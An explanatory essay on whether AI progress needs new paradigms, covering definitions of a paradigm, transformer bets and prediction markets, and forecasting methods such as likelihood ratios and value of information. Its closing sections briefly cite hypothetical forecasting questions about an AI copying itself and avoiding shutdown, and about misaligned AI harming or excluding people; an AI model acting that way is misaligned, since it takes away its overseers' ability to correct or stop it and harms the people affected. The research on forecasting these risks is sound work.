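# Will new AI paradigms keep arriving? The empirical tests proposed and the evidence that would move forecasters

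## What forecasters disagree about

Researchers have improved artificial intelligence by applying more computing power and data to existing methods, and by occasionally finding new methods that could make use of still more. Forecasters disagree about how much future progress depends on new methods and whether researchers will keep finding them. In this dispute, a new paradigm means a basic method that replaces or adds to the current one and opens a new source of improvement. Forecasters also disagree about how large a change must be to count as a new paradigm.

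Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions of it vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasters who think current methods can get there may estimate a date from trends in spending and performance, while those who think something is missing have to estimate when people will discover something that nobody can yet describe.

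### The methods in use today

The leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), and nearly all of them use the transformer, a 2017 neural-network design in which each word of a text can draw on information from the words around it. Developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate huge amounts of text, chiefly by predicting what comes next. In reasoning training, which comes later, developers use reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts, and the model learns to work through long chains of steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

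Scaling means improving a system by spending more computing power and data on a known method. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Developers were willing to pay for this because of "scaling laws", the experimental finding that each doubling of an input such as computing power cuts a model's prediction error by about the same fraction. Optimists and sceptics both cite this pattern. It has held over many orders of magnitude, but it also means that each further cut of the same proportion takes twice as much of the input as the one before.

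Scaling in practice has involved more than making models larger. In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) noted that since GPT-1, OpenAI's language model of 2018, companies have also changed the architecture and the data, then added reasoning and the ability to act as agents. She said researchers inside the companies see much of their job as finding things worth scaling. She would rather ask whether the field is on a good branch of a tree of possible technologies and, if it is not, how far back it must go. It might have to leave language models but keep deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), or it might have to leave deep learning too. Because "current methods" keep changing, two people who disagree about whether they suffice may have different methods in mind.

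### Three questions that people run together

"Does AI need a new paradigm?" sounds like one question, but a forecast needs answers to three.

One disagreement is whether current methods suffice for human-level AI. Even if a large enough transformer could reach it in principle, the inputs needed to build one could run out first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper mostly about the step beyond human level, leaves open whether scaling is enough. It suggests that the more central question may be whether anyone can sustain scaling for long enough, since money, technology and natural resources would all have to grow by many orders of magnitude.

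A separate question is how often new paradigms arrive. The arrival rate, r, is the expected number of new paradigms per year. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). If paradigms arrive once a decade on average (r = 0.1), the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. Even someone certain that LLMs will never reach human level has to take that chance seriously. That figure is for any new paradigm, though, and the next one may not supply what LLMs lack.

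Forecasters also disagree about how quickly developers can exploit a new paradigm once somebody has found it. Assume the same rate of one new paradigm per decade. If development takes five years, a paradigm must be discovered in the first five years to be fully developed within ten, and the chance of that is 39%. If development takes two years, the discovery can come any time in the first eight, which raises the chance to 55%. These numbers are invented, but they show that development speed alone can produce a gap as large as many disputes about AGI dates.

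Surveys that ask for a date combine these disagreements into one number. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a similar 2022 survey. A respondent who answers 2047 could expect either slow scaling of present methods or a discovery in the 2030s followed by fast development.

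### The main positions

Some prominent researchers have argued that scaling is enough. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours systems of AI agents over single large models, cites two examples. Reed and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in 2022 that a broadly capable, adaptable agent "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Such claims rest on what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that general methods that use a lot of computation have usually beaten attempts to build human understanding into a machine by hand.

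Few people expect scaling alone to produce AGI without new ideas. The group that Sarma and colleagues label "scaling maximalists" expects AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s, but from continued scaling together with AI-assisted research, so its forecast includes some new ideas. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman holds a similar view. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he puts himself at "70 to 80% there" and expects AGI within a couple of years, but he also credits the company's newest pre-training run to about two years of research. He forecasts a short timeline without claiming that the research is finished.

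The opposing view is that LLMs lack something that more computing power will not supply. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that systems that produce text one piece at a time don't model the world, aren't grounded in the senses and can't plan. He proposes a deep learning system that would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it, without having to predict every word or pixel. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a larger departure that combines deep learning with other approaches. He also rejects the inference that scaling will keep working because it has worked so far. He says scaling laws are empirical observations like Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip, and such trends can end.

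LeCun disagrees with the scaling camp mainly about method. He only loosely fits the group of people who think AGI is far away, though he is often placed there with Marcus. Sarma and colleagues quote him in 2024 as saying that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. That is earlier than the researchers' median of 2047.

Other insiders are hard to place for the same reason. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet that researchers could still find an architecture as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over their predecessors, and said that people should use AI to look for it. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes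 that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, from March 2026, interprets this as a retreat. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman did not say that AGI is impossible without such an architecture, and his remark fits the view that the next paradigm will arrive soon at least as well as it fits Marcus's view.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends that third position in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm but denies that AGI must therefore be far off. He estimates a 25% chance that a breakthrough as big as the LLM or deep learning will arrive within three to five years, based on how long ago earlier breakthroughs happened. He also expects developers to exploit it quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power they built is now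 available to any successor.

Alexander's second argument is much stronger than his first. He thinks leading companies have no reason to risk an unproven method while spending more on LLMs still produces results. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few months testing existing proposals, find one that works, and continue at the old pace. In the 25% estimate, new paradigms arrive at unpredictable times, but in this argument suitable ones already exist and companies adopt them when needed. The constant-rate formula describes only the first account, and evidence for one account is not necessarily evidence for the other. The argument about fast exploitation also has a weakness, because it draws on a single case, and a successor that needed different chips or a kind of data nobody has collected would lose part of the head start.

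Sarma and colleagues also identify a group of "economic skeptics", who doubt that AGI-level capabilities would quickly transform the economy. They can hold any of the views above, because their doubts are more about factories, regulation and organisational habits than about AI research methods.

### What AI researchers said when asked

The most direct poll on whether current methods suffice comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by AAAI's then president, Francesca Rossi, worked on a report covering 17 topics from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and surveyed 475 AI researchers for it (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). According to AAAI (2025), about 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies. About a fifth were students, and 53% came from North America.

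The survey asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder based its headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, on this result, but the question covered all current AI approaches, not just language models.

The 76% figure deserves only limited weight. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% took the questions on robots and other embodied AI, while 36% took those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the figure would rest on about 150 to 170 self-selected people. Reasoning models were also only months old, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether the training used for them was a "current approach" or a new one. Respondents may also have had different probabilities in mind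 for "unlikely", such as 5% or 30%.

The larger limitation is that the question covers only whether scaling is enough. LeCun could answer "very unlikely", and so could someone who accepts Alexander's whole argument and expects AGI by 2031. The 76% is evidence against the view that scaling is enough, or at least evidence that the view was unpopular among researchers in early 2025, but it isn't evidence about how soon AGI will arrive.

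No later survey seems to have repeated the question. The closest substitute is the judgement of the 12-person panel that Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI convened for its November 2026 report. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that good unused data is getting scarce and that the computing power behind the leading models has become too expensive. It expects further progress to come from better algorithms and from smaller models that reason for longer. The panel included Norvig, who in 2023 thought the chatbots of the day already had the essentials of AGI. The news publication Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. The two judgements are compatible because the panel is worried about the supply and price of data and computing power,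 while the journalists looked at how much models still improve with more of them.

### Why a rising trend does not settle it

Forecasters in all camps watch the same measures. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This measure doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Sarma and colleagues note signs of a faster pace more recently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

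Toner used METR's chart in May 2025 to show how people draw opposite conclusions from the same curve. Some extend it and predict that AI will handle month-long tasks by 2030. Others object that a 50% success rate has little practical use and that the tasks are isolated pieces of software and reasoning work.

Even with a perfect measure, anyone who extrapolates a capability trend may be assuming that breakthroughs will continue, because past breakthroughs helped produce the slope. Reasoning training arrived in the middle of METR's series, and a forecaster who extends the line may be counting on something comparable to arrive again. Alexander accepts this and extrapolates anyway, because he expects a new paradigm to take over wherever LLMs stop. Sarma and colleagues state as a limitation that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict either a breakthrough or a plateau.

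Forecasters can use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a model without a transformer has a 30% chance of leading the field within some set period if new paradigms arrive often, and a 10% chance if they arrive rarely. If such a model does take the lead in that period, the likelihood ratio is 3, and someone who began at even odds should move to three to one, or 75%, that new paradigms arrive often. If the chance were the same under both hypotheses, the ratio would be 1, and even an impressive model should not change anyone's estimate.

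## What counts as a new paradigm

A forecaster who predicts new paradigms needs a rule for recognising one. Replacing the transformer is an obvious candidate, but many people would also count a new way of training transformers, and others would count neither. AI has had from zero to about four new paradigms since 2010, depending on the definition.

### Four definitions

The term "paradigm" in this sense comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Vasant Dhar summarises Kuhn's account in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM). Scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", filling in the details of theories they already accept. The field moves to a new way of thinking when important problems build up that those theories can't handle, although people may keep using the old one, as they do with Newtonian physics.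 Each paradigm has "exemplars", the model solutions that researchers copy when they frame new problems. In *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini emphasises a field's success stories, because researchers who adopt new ones also change their goals and what they consider a good answer.

Kuhn's sense is hard to use in forecasting because nobody can identify a new paradigm until researchers in the field have changed their minds. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech who wrote a well-known guide to the transformer, described this problem in an interview (Potts, *Podcast episode*, 2022). He said he could see at once that the transformer was useful for translation, but he doubted he could have foreseen how much it would matter in the rest of machine learning.

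Dhar applies Kuhn loosely and finds four AI paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning, and what he calls "general intelligence", meaning pre-trained models such as GPT. In his history, each shift eased a bottleneck. People had to write the rules of expert systems by hand. Machine learning found rules in data, but people still had to choose which features of the data to use. Deep learning found the features too, and pre-trained models could then carry knowledge from one task to another. The last shift fits Kuhn badly, since Dhar writes that the exemplar both before and after it is the deep neural network. A strict reader of Kuhn would therefore count only one of Dhar's two new paradigms since 2010.

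Toner's technology tree sets a stricter standard, because only a move to a different branch would count as a new paradigm. She said that all the progress of the previous 10 to 15 years had come from small and medium-sized improvements. She included the transformer among them, as a big improvement on LSTMs (the recurrent networks that came before it) but not a paradigm shift. She also put reasoning and agents on the same branch as GPT-1, or on similar branches.

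Her argument for staying on the branch was that a decade and a half of fast progress needed no breakthrough, so further progress may not either. She added that researchers were only starting to scale several things, such as reasoning training and data other than text, and that widely used products supply data for the next models. But she also listed faults that had persisted in every generation up to May 2025: models made things up, misjudged their own certainty, and failed too often on difficult tasks. They also had no good way to learn on the job. A model could absorb knowledge in training or use the information in its current context, but it couldn't build up experience over six months of work. That looks like the most plausible fork in the tree, because more training of the same kind doesn't obviously fix it.

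A tree forks at every level, and Toner gives no rule for how far back a fork must lie to count as a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander uses a similar tree but asks for the latest common ancestor of today's LLMs and the first AGI. For LeCun, that ancestor is deep learning. Marcus's answer, a merger of deep learning with something else, doesn't fit on a tree. Alexander's question is better than a yes-or-no one, though nobody can score the answers before AGI exists.

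Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, add a new rung to their "ladder of generality" when a method lets people make a computer do a new task with less effort, or get more tasks done with the same effort. They count machine learning as a rung because it let programmers collect examples instead of spelling out the logic.

### Five hard cases

Whether the transformer and reasoning training count as new paradigms depends on which of these definitions is used. The same is true of training on human feedback, mixture-of-experts models and hybrids. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones people prefer, which helped turn text predictors into chatbots. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers divide part of the network into many sub-networks and send each piece of text through only a few of them, so the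 model can be larger without using more computation to run. Hybrids replace some of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones. Attention compares each piece of text with every earlier piece, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent layer reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses detail.

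Dhar and Toner commented on only some of these cases, so several entries below come from applying their criteria. Deep learning took off in the early 2010s, just inside the window. The bottom row uses the loosest sense, in which a method only has to open a new source of improvement.

| Definition | Transformer | Human feedback | Reasoning training | Mixture of experts, hybrids | Count since 2010 |
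|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner: a different branch | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Kuhn, read strictly: a new exemplar | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Dhar: new sources and scope of knowledge | As part of pre-training | No | Debatable | No | 2 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: less effort per task | As part of pre-training | Yes | Debatable | No | 3 or 4 |
| A new source of improvement | Yes | Debatable | Yes | No | 3 or 4 |

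The definitions disagree most about reasoning training. It leaves the network's architecture unchanged but adds the model's own attempts to the training data, and Dhar treats a new source of data as one mark of a new paradigm. Users of a reasoning model type the same requests as before but get more done, which might or might not count as a new rung on the ladder. In the loosest sense reasoning training clearly counts, since it gave developers a new way to turn computing power into better answers, and Alexander includes it in his list of landmark discoveries. But in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka writes that a closely related practice, using more computing power while a model answers, "is not a new paradigm", and notes that LLM platforms already use some such techniques.

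These counts matter because forecasters turn them into rates. If one new paradigm has arrived in the 16 years since 2010, the constant-rate formula gives a 27% chance of at least one more in the next five years. If four have arrived, it gives 71%. Two people who agree on every historical fact can differ this much because they define a paradigm differently. But someone who gets to 71% by counting human feedback as a paradigm has only forecast another advance about as big as human feedback, and LeCun and Marcus think AI needs something much bigger. An argument is therefore invalid if it uses a loose definition to estimate how often paradigms arrive and a strict one to judge how much the next one will matter.

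### A bet on the transformer

People who want a question they can resolve usually ask about architecture, which seems more concrete than "paradigm". The best-known attempt is a bet between Rush and Jonathan Frankle, whom Rush described in 2022 as a professor at Harvard. Manifold's play-money prediction market *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the terms. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still hold "the state-of-the-art position" in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", and Rush bet that it would not.

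While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, Rush concluded that nothing important had changed in their core structure. The innovations had been in data, pre-training and extensions, and someone could still roughly use code from 2017. He wondered whether that would hold for another five years. He was also interested in S4, a state space model related to recurrent networks, and liked the idea that a researcher with a small budget could come up with something radically new.

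By October 2022 he already expected to lose, for reasons that had little to do with which architecture was best. He told Potts that teams training very large models have to plan years ahead and avoid big changes. Engineers then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes alternatives even harder to try. He called it a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing. If Frankle wins, it may be because nobody found a better architecture or because nobody with enough money tried one.

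Frankle looks likely to win. TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (June 2026) still called the transformer the reference architecture for serious AI, and attributed this to how smoothly it improves as developers add data and computing power. He could still lose over the meaning of "Transformer-like". Potts asked Rush about diffusion models, which produce an output by gradually removing noise. Rush replied that Imagen, a diffusion-based image generator, was still mostly a transformer with a diffusion model on top, and that he would have to talk to Frankle about such cases. A trader on Manifold later relayed Rush's view that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. Another trader raised hybrids such as Jamba, but neither Rush nor Frankle appears to have ruled on them there.

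There is no clean mathematical boundary between paradigms either. In attention, the model computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for each piece of text. The output at position t is a weighted sum of the values so far, and the weight on position s depends on how well q_t matches k_s. In a variant called linear attention, the weight is the dot product of the two, so the output is the sum of (q_t · k_s)v_s over all s up to t. Since q_t appears in every term, the model can keep a running total, S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, and compute the output as S_t q_t. A network that updates a fixed-size memory one step at a time is recurrent, so the same layer can be described as either attention or recurrence. Standard attention can't be rewritten this way because it passes the weights through an exponential function and normalises them, which prevents q_t from being factored out of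 the sum.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention does most of the mixing of information between pieces of text. Linear attention qualifies, so a model could replace nearly all its standard attention with linear attention and still count as a transformer.

### Why two forecasting sites disagree

Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of trading, has almost the same question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), written by the users will_aldred and elifland. In October 2024, its 13 forecasters put the chance that transformers would still lead at 72%. The forecast rose to 90% by February 2025 and stood at 98% in November 2025, with 19 forecasters. The Manifold market on the Frankle–Rush bet was at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

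Neither the difference in dates nor the wording explains the gap. Manifold's odds were rising, so figures from the same month would probably be further apart. "Transformer models" on Metaculus is if anything narrower than "Transformer-like", so it should get lower odds, not higher ones.

The traders' incentives give more reason to doubt the price. In April 2026 a trader who believed the 98% could buy at 64% and expect a gain of about 53% in under nine months. With real money at stake, traders would probably have kept buying until the price rose enough to remove that gain. Manifold's 129 traders had only play money to gain, and many may have stopped checking the market. They also had to guess how hybrids would be judged, and the market creator's account was listed as deleted. A trader who was sure that a hybrid would lead, but only about two-thirds sure that it would count, would pay roughly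 the April price.

Another market fits this explanation. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* was at 63% in October 2025 for a "transformer-like" model, with the creator as sole judge. If traders thought a rival was steadily overtaking the transformer, they should have given clearly lower odds for a deadline one year later. Both markets are small, and this one had only about ten traders, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, Manifold's 64% does not imply a 36% chance of a new architecture.

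A "Yes" resolution wouldn't show that new paradigms had stopped arriving, either. The transformer could survive because the new ideas were about training rather than architecture. One trader sold a "No" position after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning.

### Asking about the next paradigm directly

Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* covers more than changes in architecture. It counts the move from GPT models to OpenAI's reasoning models as one paradigm change and offers half-year periods as possible answers for when the next will arrive. Its text describes the question as "fuzzy". Smarter models and larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) don't count, and handling images or audio mostly doesn't. The advance has to be "on the order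 of a near-infinite context window or an autonomous agent API".

In July 2025, the odds on Manifold added up to about 75% for a new paradigm by the end of 2026. Three traders had set them, leaving 10% on the first half of 2025, which was already over. They might have neglected to update it, but leaving it there could also be right, because Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Willison calls it the most prominent "coding agent", a system that writes code, runs it, inspects the results and continues from there. If Claude Code meets the question's condition about autonomous agents, the next paradigm arrived about five months after o1-preview. Toner would put it on the same branch as GPT-1. Manifold's staff resolve the question, so the answer depends on which classification they find more natural. Traders suggested other candidates, including models that reason in an internal numerical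 form and models that update continuously.

Stricter rules have produced stranger results. To count for Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, a model must differ meaningfully from a transformer or combine one with something else, and it must also be much better in some important way. A mixture of experts doesn't qualify, but a diffusion-based language model could. When a trader asked about continual learning, the question's creator replied that it was a learning paradigm and largely independent of the criteria. So a model that could learn from months of work, an ability Toner listed among those GPTs lack, would not count unless it also had a new architecture.

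Other questions have had simpler defects. The title of Manifold's *LLMs by EOY 2025* named one rival to the transformer, but its rules would also have counted any other design that beat both. A trader pointed this out, and the creator deleted the sentence that allowed it. Another Manifold question, on whether AGI needed anything beyond transformers, relies partly on statements by leading researchers, who already disagree about it.

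Question writers could do better by dropping the word "paradigm" and asking separately about architecture, the main training method, and whether a model keeps learning after release. They would need to decide in advance how to classify hybrids. Someone outside the company that built the leading model would still have to know how it works.

### Methods that nobody has announced

Companies now commonly keep details of their leading models secret, so it has become hard to find out which architectures they use. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford laboratory, asserts that closed companies, "even Google", already use architectures based on Mamba, a successor to S4, and keep quiet because they see these ideas as competitive advantages. The laboratory says that Mamba-based designs came out of its own work,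 so it has an interest in the claim, and outsiders can't check it. If the claim is true, the Frankle–Rush bet could already depend on the ruling about hybrids.

Some new methods are difficult to hide. OpenAI advertised o1-preview's reasoning, and users could see that it spent longer on hard questions. A new kind of layer might show up only as a lower price or faster handling of long documents, which could also come from better chips or, in the case of price, discounting. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can inspect its architecture, but this shows only that a method was in use by that date. A secretive competitor may have had it for years.

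When nobody can see inside a model, a question's default rule may decide the result. Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters* resolves "No" if nobody can establish the parameter count, so a company could cause a "No" by keeping its model's details secret. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* has the opposite default for a related problem, resolving in favor of transformers if the evaluations are too close to call.

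Secrecy also distorts the historical count. Suppose new paradigms arrive once a decade on average and companies keep each one secret for two years. Then there is an 18% chance (1 − e^(−0.2)) that at least one is secretly in use now. At the rate of four in 16 years, the chance is 39%. Seeing no new paradigm in the last year or two is therefore weak evidence that they have stopped arriving.

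## What makes a data point informative, and what has moved forecasters so far

Even if companies kept nothing secret, a year without a new paradigm would be weak evidence, because forecasters on both sides expected most years to pass without one. Many other events that people argue about also have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they can't settle the dispute.

### Arrivals and silence

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of two hypotheses, a fast one in which a new paradigm arrives every 5 years on average and a slow one in which one arrives every 30 years. Under the constant-rate formula, the chance of three years without an arrival is e^(−3/5), or 55%, on the fast hypothesis and e^(−3/30), or 90%, on the slow one. Three years without an arrival would therefore favour the slow hypothesis by only 1.65 to 1 and lower the forecaster's confidence in the fast one from 50% to 38%.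 The chance of at least one arrival in those three years is 45% on the fast hypothesis and 9.5% on the slow one, so an arrival would favour the fast hypothesis by about 4.7 to 1 and raise the forecaster's confidence in it from 50% to 83%.

| Years watched | If nothing arrives: odds for the slow view | Fast view falls to | If something arrives: odds for the fast view | Fast view rises to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
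| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 46% | 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 1.65 to 1 | 38% | 4.7 to 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 2.3 to 1 | 30% | 4.1 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 5.3 to 1 | 16% | 3.1 to 1 | 75% |
| 14 | 10 to 1 | 9% | 2.5 to 1 | 72% |

It would take about 14 years without an arrival for the evidence to reach 10 to 1 against the fast view. If the exact date of every arrival is known, each arrival multiplies the odds on the fast view by 6, the ratio of the two rates, and each year of waiting multiplies them by 0.85, so one arrival offsets almost 11 years without one.

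Years without an arrival still count as evidence. The forecaster in the example sees a 27% chance of an arrival within three years, which would raise their confidence to 83%, and a 73% chance of none, which would lower it to 38%. Weighted by those chances, the two average to the 50% they started with. Anyone who would become much more confident after an arrival has to become slightly less confident in each year without one. A forecaster who treats o1-preview as proof that paradigms keep coming, but doesn't lower their confidence after each year without a new one, is breaking this rule.

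The 4.7-to-1 ratio also holds only if everyone can recognise a new paradigm. Suppose that in any three years without a real one, there is a 30% chance that people call something a new paradigm anyway. The probability of an announcement is then 62% on the fast hypothesis and 37% on the slow one, so an announcement favours the fast view by only 1.7 to 1. A loose definition can therefore make an announcement about as weak a signal as three years of silence. If new paradigms stayed secret for two years, silence would be a weaker signal too, and three quiet years would favour the slow view by 1.2 to 1 instead of 1.65 to 1.

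The absence of a new paradigm is even weaker evidence against Alexander's second argument, that companies will switch to an existing alternative once scaling stops working. People who believe this and people who think no alternative exists both expect no switch while scaling still works, so even a decade of successful scaling without one shouldn't change either view much. The two groups would expect different things in the months after scaling stalls.

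### Value of information and value of discrimination

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, has developed measures for comparing possible tests. The value of information is the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change their forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, write U for the "ultimate question" that a forecaster cares about and c for a possible crux. In their notation:

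VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no question it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The formula gives how much a forecaster's expected score improves from using p instead of q when p is right, if the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It weights each possible change of mind by how likely it is, so a shocking event that almost nobody expects can get a lower value than a dull one with even odds.

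A forecaster who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by its maximum, the value of being told the answer to U. They call this the percentage of maximum. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her catastrophe forecast rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. That question scores about 2% of the maximum for her, which counted as a good score in their study.

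The value of discrimination concerns two people instead of one. It is the amount by which they expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. For forecasters a and b, define the disagreement as

D = KL(P_a(U) ‖ P_b(U)) + KL(P_b(U) ‖ P_a(U))

This adds what each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. Then

VOD = D now − [P(c) × D if c + P(not c) × D if not c]

Since the two may also disagree about P(c), the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means that they expect to disagree less after learning the answer, and a negative result means that they expect to disagree more.

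In the example Rosenberg and colleagues use to explain this measure, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes transformative economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Finding out whether it happens would remove over 99% of their disagreement, because they disagree only about how likely the growth is. If they agreed on that but disagreed about how the growth would affect the risk of extinction, finding out could increase their disagreement.

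We can also apply these measures to the invented paradigm rates. For the forecaster at 50%, three years of watching would yield about 12% of the maximum. Suppose two other people are 80% and 20% confident in the fast view. An arrival would move them to 95% and 54%, and three years without one would move them to 71% and 13%. Their expected disagreement falls by about 11%. Even this small reduction requires them to use the same two hypotheses and the same definition of a paradigm.

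### The search for better questions

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than forecasting sites do. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, not whether new paradigms would arrive. From May 2022 to October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. In about an hour, each person was asked to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of that risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with rules for resolving them.

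Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a small set for slower ratings, at roughly 20 minutes a question, and compared 13 of their own questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the researchers' own were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among those that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

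The highest-scoring question, at 6.3% of the maximum, was about AI killing more than a million people without any human intending it, and the response being ineffective. A question about AI systems shutting many people out of voting, travel, banking or jobs came second, at 3.6%. The highest-scoring popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce a solution to aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Popular questions about AI making films and language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

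The ninefold gain is less solid than the p-value suggests. Much of the score for the question about AI shutting people out came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That scenario accounts for 0.05% (0.5% × 10%), half of this person's total risk. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that forecaster, while three of the others would not have changed their forecasts at all. No difference between individual questions was significant after McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The popular questions were also easy to beat, since people mostly write questions for forecasting sites out of interest in the answers, not to learn about extinction.

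A few of the 75 questions concerned AI methods. One interviewee asked whether developers would train the leading systems with reinforcement learning that works well even when feedback comes only after long intervals. Reasoning training, which OpenAI brought to market about a year after the study ended, is closely related. Another interviewee asked whether deep learning would stall. The answer would have counted as "yes" if private investment in AI fell below its 2018 level, or if forecasting sites, prediction markets and surveys all indicated that deep learning was no longer promising or that advanced AI was at least 20 years further away than people thought in 2023. Other interviewees suggested questions about how fast better algorithms reduce the cost of training.

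None of these questions reached the slower round of ratings, so there is no careful estimate of how much they would have moved anyone. The quick round is a poor guide to their value. As a check, the researchers kept two questions from the bottom half of the rankings, and the experts rated one of them, on AI making purchases by itself, second among the 2030 questions. One way of resolving the question about deep learning hitting a wall uses forecasters' opinions, so the result might show that many people had changed their minds without showing whether they were right.

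Small groups of experts, four to six for each question, rated the questions separately. They expected to learn about nine times as much from questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070 as from those that resolve by 2030 (p = .043). People who hope that the next few years will settle long-range disputes about AI may therefore be disappointed.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute also tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

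By the end, the concerned group's median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A selection of their questions shows that the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The figures for these questions are median percentages of the maximum value of information.

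| What would happen by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Major powers go to war | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evidence of misaligned AI appears | 1.74% | 0.05% |
| Researchers find a solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 0.43% | 1.15% |
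| Lethal technologies advance | 0.00% | 0.45% |
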